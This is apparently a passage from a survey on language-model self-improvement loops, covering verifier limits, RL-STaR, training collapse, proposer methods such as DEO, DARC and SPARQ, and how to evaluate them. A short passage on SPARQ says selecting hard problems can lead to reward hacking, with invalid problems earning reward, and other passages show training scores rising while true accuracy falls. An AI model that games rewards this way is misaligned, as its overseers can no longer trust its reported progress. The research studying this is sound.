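Checking whether a whole update is an improvement is harder still. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if the systems can be arbitrary programs and the proposed updates can refer to themselves, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Adding randomness or hiding the check from the proposer doesn't help. A limited test on a finite list of proposals avoids the problem but guarantees improvement only on that test.

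The true score can fall while the limited score rises. Suppose a solver answers 60% of 10,000 questions correctly, including 60 of the 100 that the test covers. If each update corrects the answer to one tested question and breaks the answers to ten untested ones, the test score reaches 80% after 20 updates, while overall accuracy falls to 58.2%.

### Training on one's own correct solutions

A perfect check on final answers can still accept solutions with bad reasoning. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has a solver attempt a fixed set of questions with known answers, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and trains the solver on them. Some of these solutions contain errors that happen to cancel out. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL-STaR* that, under certain conditions, such solutions eventually disappear.

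The theorem assumes that every solution has the same number of steps, that each step has the same number of possible results, and that each result depends only on the one before. It also assumes that training reproduces the frequencies in the kept solutions exactly. At each step, the starting solver mixes the correct rule, with weight δ, and uniform guessing, with weight 1 − δ. If δ is above zero at every step, or at every step but one, the solver converges to the correct rule at every step. If δ is zero at two or more steps, training does not change the solver.

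Suppose a problem has two steps, each with two possible results, so that a second error undoes the first. The solver gets each step right 60% of the time (δ = 0.2). It makes no errors in 36% of its solutions and two errors in 16%, so 52% end correctly. Of the solutions that end correctly, 69% (36/52) have both steps correct, and training on all the solutions that end correctly raises the solver's accuracy at each step to 69%.

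| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step correct | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Final answer correct | 52.0% | 57.4% | 72.5% | 92.8% | 99.7% |

The result depends on how accurate the solver is at the start. If it initially got each step right only 40% of the time, solutions with two errors would outnumber those with none. The same procedure would still push its final-answer accuracy towards 100%, but the solver would end up getting both steps wrong every time. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the solver never does worse than guessing.

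Chang and colleagues tested the theory on small language models prepared to meet most of its assumptions, using tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models gave extra weight to the most common steps in their training data. When the models initially guessed at two steps, their other steps still improved, contrary to the theorem, but final accuracy never came close to its maximum.

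### A rise to 81% and a fall to nearly zero

Larger models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can succeed at verified tasks and later fail at them. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of competitive-programming problems, with no proposer, and rewarded only programs that passed the tests. In a single run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

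Stopping in time made a large difference. When Lin restarted training from the model saved at step 50, the pass rate was 81% after 20 more steps, but when training restarted from the model saved at step 150, the pass rate ended at zero. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version, a common safeguard, didn't prevent the collapse. In the second of three consecutive training blocks, the pass rate ended at 75% without the penalty and 10% with it. In the third, it ended at 22% without the penalty and 8% with it.

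Lin then trained the model in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps and repeated this with different random seeds. The early-stopping version started each new block from the previous block's best model and set the new block's length based on the step at which that model had appeared.

| Training of the 7B model | Final pass rate | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
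| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

GRPO raised the final average, but the pass rate still fell about 17 points from its peak to the end of a typical block, as it did under REINFORCE. If these scores are comparable with the 25% at the start of the long run, none of the four methods left the model clearly better than it began.

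This doesn't contradict the RL-STaR theorem, because gradient steps on a limited sample of programs don't reproduce the frequencies of correct solutions exactly. Lin thinks the model narrowed to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards, but the main experiments measured only the pass rate, not the variety of its programs.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of narrowing in mathematics. One of their six runs checked answers against reference answers rather than votes, and its accuracy still fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. Over the same period, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

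### What each result assumes

The proposer is central to Chen and Li's growth theorem, but most of the results here concern the solver and the verifier. The last row of the table is an experimental finding.

| Result | Assumptions | What follows | Is the proposer modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information limit, Wang and colleagues | The loop uses no outside information about the target | Information about the target can't increase | Only as part of the process that generates data |
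| One-way permutations, cited by Liu and colleagues | Such functions exist, and the learner has limited computation | Inputs are harder to predict from outputs than outputs from inputs | No |
| Falling gain, Wang and colleagues | The small model fits perfectly, and neither part of the gain rises | The gain per round can't rise | Only through the text it writes |
| Biased verifier, Yi and colleagues | Linear regression with a fixed yes-or-no verifier | Early gains are possible, but the model converges to the verifier's estimate | No |
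| Limits of checking, *The Self-Improvement Problem* | Arbitrary programs and self-referential updates | No check that always finishes accepts all improvements and nothing else | Yes, but it proposes updates, not questions |
| RL-STaR, Chang and colleagues | Known answers, exact fitting, and better than guessing at all steps or all but one | The solver converges to correct reasoning | No, the questions are fixed |
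| Rise and collapse, Lin | Fixed programming problems, checked by tests | The pass rate rises, then falls within the same run | No, the questions are fixed |

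## What training the proposer adds, and how to measure it

The theorems in the previous section establish little about the proposer, so the case for training one rests on experiments. The table compares the main systems.

| System | What it proposes | Proposer's reward | Check on answers | Solver's update | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | Agreement near one half | Majority vote | GRPO | None | False labels, invalid and repetitive questions |
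| Absolute Zero | Python tasks | 1 − p, but 0 at the extremes | Running the program | Policy gradient | Each valid task has a solution | Collapse without the filter |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean theorems | Difficulty times the Guide's score | Lean | Imitation of accepted proofs | Accepted proofs are valid | Convoluted theorems without the Guide |
| SOAR | Sets of questions with answers | Measured gain on target problems | None | Reinforcement learning | None | High cost, mostly wrong answers |
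| INFUSER | Questions about documents | Estimated gain on target problems | None | Reinforcement learning | The estimate is accurate for small steps | Poor estimates from few target problems |
| *CompassPlay* | Python tasks or Lean theorems | Similarity to reference gradients | Running the program, or Lean | Policy gradient | None | Copies of known theorems |
| HiLL | Hints | Mixed results with little reliance on the hint | Reference answer | GRPO | A lower bound on the current unaided pass rate | Hints that leak the answer |
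| eva | Rewritten requests | None | Reward model | Usually DPO | Lowest worst-case regret, at an equilibrium | Overlooks requests with uniformly bad replies |
| Self-RedTeam | Disguised requests | The defender's mistakes | Classifier | Policy gradient | Safe replies, at an equilibrium | Many attacks still succeed |

Only eva leaves its proposer untrained. None of the guarantees shows that a trained proposer does better than an untrained one.

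### Freezing the proposer

Training the proposer usually helps, but the gain varies widely. It added 4.9 points to the 4B model's mathematics average in R-Zero, but Chen and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.4 points in the 4B average for INFUSER. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a frozen proposer helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of conjecture the proposer wrote.

Other systems show similar differences. In *SCOPE* (2026), a loop for open-ended tasks, the solver gained 3.4 points over three rounds when the proposer trained throughout and 0.8 when it was frozen after the first round. By the third round, the frozen proposer's tasks had become too easy, with an average score of 0.71 instead of about 0.5. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, freezing the proposer from the start lowered performance by 2.1 points. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning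 for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports small gains with a frozen proposer and losses on some benchmarks that require several searches.

These comparisons leave open whether the proposer's weights have to change, because a system can also keep the proposer frozen and adapt its questions by rewriting and selecting them.

### Direct Self-Evolving Optimization

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, do this with a method called DEO. Their starting point is a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best possible proposer under such a penalty writes question x with probability

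q(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DEO tries to sample from this distribution directly:

1. A frozen copy of the original model writes 2,000 questions.
2. The same frozen model rewrites each question, for example by adding a condition or by asking for an input instead of an output.
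3. The current solver answers each rewrite nine times. The reward is R-Zero's tent, with a penalty for repetition.
4. A rewrite with a higher reward replaces the old question. One with a lower reward replaces it with probability e^((new reward − old reward)/β), where β is 0.1.
5. After five passes through steps 2 to 4, the solver trains on majority votes, as in R-Zero.

Ignoring the penalty, a question's reward is 0.89 if five of its nine answers agree, 0.67 if six agree, and 0.22 if eight agree. A rewrite that lowers agreement from eight to five is therefore always accepted, and one that raises it from five to six is accepted about 11% of the time.

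This procedure imitates the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when Z is unknown. The exact algorithm also corrects for how likely the model is to write each question and to make each rewrite. DEO leaves out this correction, so its questions follow the formula only loosely.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

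| Solver | Before training | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | DEO | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

DEO also took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero on the same eight GPUs. But R-Zero used much larger pools of questions in its two Qwen runs, so some of the time saved in those runs may have come from DEO's smaller pool. DEO used more computation than the version without rewriting.

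The accuracy differences are less certain than the time saved. After two rounds, the 4B model scored 48.1 with R-Zero and 47.7 with each of the other two methods. DEO led after three rounds only because the other methods' scores fell. On Omni-MATH, a separate test of 2,000 questions, the three methods scored within 0.8 points of each other for every solver.

DEO never updates the question-writer, so it can use a model whose weights are unavailable. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the questions, the 4B solver's average rose from 47.6 to 49.6. Almost all of the increase comes from one 30-problem benchmark, where the score rose from 6.7% to 20%, equivalent to solving four more problems.

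### What DEO's theorem guarantees

Deng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the solver's average uncertainty in an idealized version of DEO. They define uncertainty on a question as 1 minus the probability of the solver's most common answer. The bound holds for the original model's questions and for every distribution of questions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of them. As the number of questions and votes grows, the bound falls towards a floor that depends on how certain this type of model can become.

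A solver can be certain and wrong, so a corollary also bounds its errors. The bound includes the share of questions on which the starting solver's most common answer is wrong, and more training doesn't reduce that share. The bound therefore guarantees that single answers approach the accuracy of the starting solver's majority vote, but not that the solver learns answers it couldn't produce before.

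The proof assumes exact sampling from the formula, a solver update that fits its data perfectly, and a condition on the gradients near the starting weights. It also assumes that the starting solver's most common answer to every question leads the next by at least a margin γ, which is hard to reconcile with a search for questions that split the vote. One term of the bound contains e^(−mγ²/8), where m is the number of votes. For a margin of 0.2 and nine votes, this factor is 0.96. Reducing it to 0.001 at the same margin would take about 1,400 votes per question.

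### DARC: a proposer that finishes training first

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) still train the proposer, but without continually adapting it to the current solver. They argue that such adaptation is unstable because each solver update changes what the proposer should write.

Their theorem uses a toy model in which a solver of ability s answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s−d))). The proposer's target for this probability is one half. If s is 0 and d is 0.3, the pass rate is 43%, so the proposer makes its questions slightly easier. But if s meanwhile rises to 0.5, the pass rate on the old questions is already 55%, and easier questions move it further from one half.

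The theorem shows that this can happen whenever the solver improves by more than the proposer's current error. However, it covers only one update. In the next round, the questions would be too easy and the proposer would make them harder, so the theorem establishes that the proposer can lag behind the solver but doesn't establish a collapse.

DARC avoids the lag by training the proposer against a fixed solver. The proposer receives a document and a target pass rate τ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and writes a question. If a judge model finds that the question is based on the document, the reward is 1 − |p − τ|, where p is the fixed solver's pass rate. Otherwise the reward is −1. For example, a question with τ = 0.2 that the solver answers correctly three times out of eight earns 1 − 0.175 = 0.825.

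The proposer then stops learning and writes the whole training set, which the system sorts from easy to hard. The solver labels each question by voting on the answer with access to the document, then trains to give the same answer without it.

DARC raised the 4B model's average over nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 52.2 and the 8B model's from 49.9 to 56.3. R-Zero, which had no documents, reached 48.2 and 53.7. SPICE, which keeps training its proposer alongside the solver, reached 50.2 and 53.9 on the same documents as DARC. This suggests that a proposer doesn't need to follow the solver's progress, although SPICE and DARC also differ in other ways.

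Training the proposer made a smaller difference. When a general-purpose Qwen3-4B model wrote the questions instead, the 4B solver's mathematics average fell from 66.7 to 65.5 and its general average from 34.1 to 32.7.

The questions also transferred well to another solver. An 8B solver trained on the questions written for the 4B model scored 70.9 on mathematics, compared with 71.1 in the main 8B experiment.

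### SPARQ: a larger question-writer

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) does not train its question-writer. The question-writer rewrites problems from MATH's training set, and the solver, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, attempts each new problem 16 times. The system keeps problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and fine-tunes the solver on its own successful solutions.

With a 27-billion-parameter writer, the solver's accuracy on MATH rose from 38% to 47%. A 9-billion-parameter writer raised it by 7.5 points. A 2-billion-parameter writer, though much smaller than the solver, raised it by about 5 points, more than half the gain from the largest writer.

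Havrilla and colleagues also tried feeding the hardest new problems back to the writer as starting points. A version that also aimed for variety reached only 44%. Problems with low pass rates were more often invalid, and rewriting an invalid problem tends to produce another invalid one. Selection alone can therefore lead to reward hacking, even when no proposer is being trained.

Difficulty was still useful for choosing training data. With 32,768 training examples chosen from a fixed pool, harder problems raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points over easier ones.

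### Gains that don't come from the questions

A solver can improve during a loop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the questions. Fan and colleagues tested one such reason by training the 4B model to predict the text of DARC's documents, without any questions. This raised its mathematics average by 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for DARC. For the 8B model, the gains were 2.2 and 7.8 points.

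The choice of base model can matter even more. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved substantially on several benchmarks when training rewarded incorrect answers, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models of similar size did not. The paper attributes this to Qwen having memorized some of the test material, which the training leads it to recall. Many proposer experiments used Qwen models, so part of their gains could also come from memorization.

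*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different saved versions of OLMo 2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. The versions gained different amounts, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

Reinforcement learning may do more than bring out existing abilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found in small controlled experiments that an accurate reward for partial progress could teach behaviour that the base model almost never produced, while a reward for final success alone couldn't.

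### Self-play from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence of a base model's abilities by starting both the proposer and the solver from random weights. The proposer writes short programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so no filter is needed.

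A reward for unpredictable output would fail here, because a program can simply output random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when learning from its output would change the solver's weights along the same line as its recent learning. If θ_e is the solver's weights after round e, the reward is

|∇L(y; θ_e) · P(θ_{e/2} − θ_e)|,

where L(y; θ_e) is the solver's loss on the output y, and P rescales each weight as the AdamW optimizer would. Sequences the solver has already mastered have gradients near zero, and random ones should have gradients that point in unrelated directions.

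They tested the solver on natural data that neither model had trained on, although they used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The table gives the loss in bits per byte for models with 1 million parameters. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. The middle column shows results when the system gave each program's reward to another program in the same batch.

| Data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Trained proposer |
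|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |

The trained proposer was clearly better than random programs. But when the rewards were shuffled, so that they couldn't teach the proposer which programs are useful, about three quarters of the improvement on text and over a third of the improvement on images remained. The system also replays and mutates earlier programs, which may account for much of what remained.

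As models grew and trained for longer, the loss followed the curve L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and E is the floor the loss approaches. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation would shrink the gap between the loss and its floor by about 25%. Published values of α for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. These values compare only how fast the loss approaches its floor, and the floor itself should be higher for a model that has never seen natural data, because it can't know any facts about the world.

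The result is still far from a useful language model. A predictor using only the frequency of each character in English would need between 4 and 5 bits per character, fewer than the small solver's 5.34 bits per byte. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on randomly generated grammars gave better results on text and code. Self-play did speed up later training on natural audio. A model that started from the self-play weights converged after 320 million bytes, compared with 496 million from random weights, not counting the self-play itself. By the end, it had lost most of its advantage in loss over the model that started from random weights.

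### Why training scores mislead

Cowsik and colleagues could measure progress on data from outside the loop. The scores that a loop produces about itself are much harder to interpret. Suppose a solver improves while its proposer learns to write harder questions:

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 50% | 18% |
| New solver | 73% | 38% |

In the training log, the score falls from 50% to 38%, although the new solver is better on both sets. Conversely, training reward can rise while accuracy falls if the questions get easier, or if the reward measures agreement, as in some variants of Absolute Zero.

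Filling in the full table requires saving the solver and the questions from every round, then testing each solver on each round's questions. Fan and colleagues did this for R-Zero, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to supply the correct answers. The questions became harder in the third round, easier for every solver in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth.

Saved solvers can also make scores comparable between proposers. *Ask-E* (2026) gives a proposer two fixed solvers and lets it probe them with trial questions. The proposer then writes a final question, and succeeds if exactly one of the two solvers gives the same answer as a third solver. Since the solvers never change, a better score means a better proposer, at least for this task.

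### A sound test

The main measure should be accuracy on a fixed set of questions and answers from outside the training loop. The questions should be newer than the base model's training data, to rule out memorization. Researchers should use a separate set to decide when to stop training, because choosing the best round by its score on the test questions inflates the result.

To find out what training the proposer adds, the test should compare at least four versions:

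1. The solver trains on existing questions, with no proposer.
2. A frozen proposer writes the questions.
3. A frozen proposer writes the questions, and the system rewrites or selects them to suit the current solver.
4. The proposer trains.

Each version should get the same total computation, including what it uses to write, check and score questions. Comparing versions after the same number of rounds favours the one that uses more computation per round. With equal totals, a version without proposer training can use the computation it saves on more questions or more solver updates. CompassPlay compares rewards at equal GPU-hours, which is a good example to follow.

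The experiment also needs several base models from different families and a control that gives random rewards for the same questions. If the solver improves just as much under random rewards, the answers did not contribute to its improvement.

The test set has to be large enough to detect small gains. For two solvers with accuracy near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about three percentage points on 500 questions and 0.7 on 10,000, if their errors are independent. Scores also vary between training runs. If they vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two versions' average scores over three runs each still has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than some of the gains reported for trained proposers.

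### MathDuels and the Rasch model

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores proposers and solvers together. Each of 19 models writes 30 mathematics problems and attempts the problems written by the others. To write a problem, a model writes its own instructions, follows them, and then makes the result harder. If any solver's answer differs from the proposer's, a verifier model checks whether the problem is valid and which answer is correct.

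Raw accuracy would be unfair, because no model has to answer its own problems. Suppose three models are equally able, but one writes much harder problems than the others. It escapes the hardest problems in the contest, so it gets the highest score. MathDuels corrects for this with the Rasch model, which uses the same formula as DARC's toy theorem:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s−d))).

Rearranging gives s − d = ln(P/(1 − P)), so pass rates reveal differences between ability and difficulty. Take the table of old and new solvers above, and set the old solver's ability to 0:

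- The old solver gets 50% on the old questions, so their difficulty is −ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.
- The new solver gets 73% on the old questions, so its ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
- The old solver gets 18% on the new questions, so their difficulty is −ln(0.18/0.82), or about 1.5.

The model then predicts that the new solver will answer 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%, of the new questions correctly, as in the table. Real results never fit exactly, so MathDuels chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely, with a small penalty on extreme difficulties. One unit equals about 174 points on the chess rating scale, so the new solver is about 174 points stronger than the old one, and the new questions are about 261 points harder.

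A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems. If the author's own answer to a problem was wrong, a cap limits how much that problem can count.

| Model | Solver rating | Author rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 | 1473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 | 1624 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 | 1020 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 | 1226 |

Grok 4.20 was far better than the low-effort Gemini 3 Flash at solving problems but worse at writing hard ones. A good solver therefore isn't always a good author, which is one reason to test the two roles separately in a loop.

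The contest also gets harder as stronger models join. Of the problems written by the two newest entrants, 27.6% were missed by at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. However, 39% of all valid problems were answered correctly by every solver, so those problems didn't distinguish between the models.

GPT-5.4 was both a contestant and the verifier. When Xu and colleagues repeated the checks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to exclude a problem. The verifier acts only when answers differ, so neither model would have caught a problem that its author and all the solvers got wrong in the same way.

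The same method could rate the saved proposers and solvers from every round of a loop, if the Rasch model fits. The Rasch model gives each solver a single ability, so it can't represent a solver that has improved at algebra but got worse at geometry. In *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), it fit language models' results on a Chinese university entrance exam less well than predicting the average score did.

The author rating also measures difficulty rather than usefulness for training, and SOAR's comparison of rewards suggests that the two can differ. A more direct test of a proposer is to train new, identical solvers on its questions. Cowsik and colleagues did this with several collections of programs, each gathered up to a later point in their proposer's training. Each solver trained on the same amount of data, and those trained on later collections were better at predicting text, audio and images.
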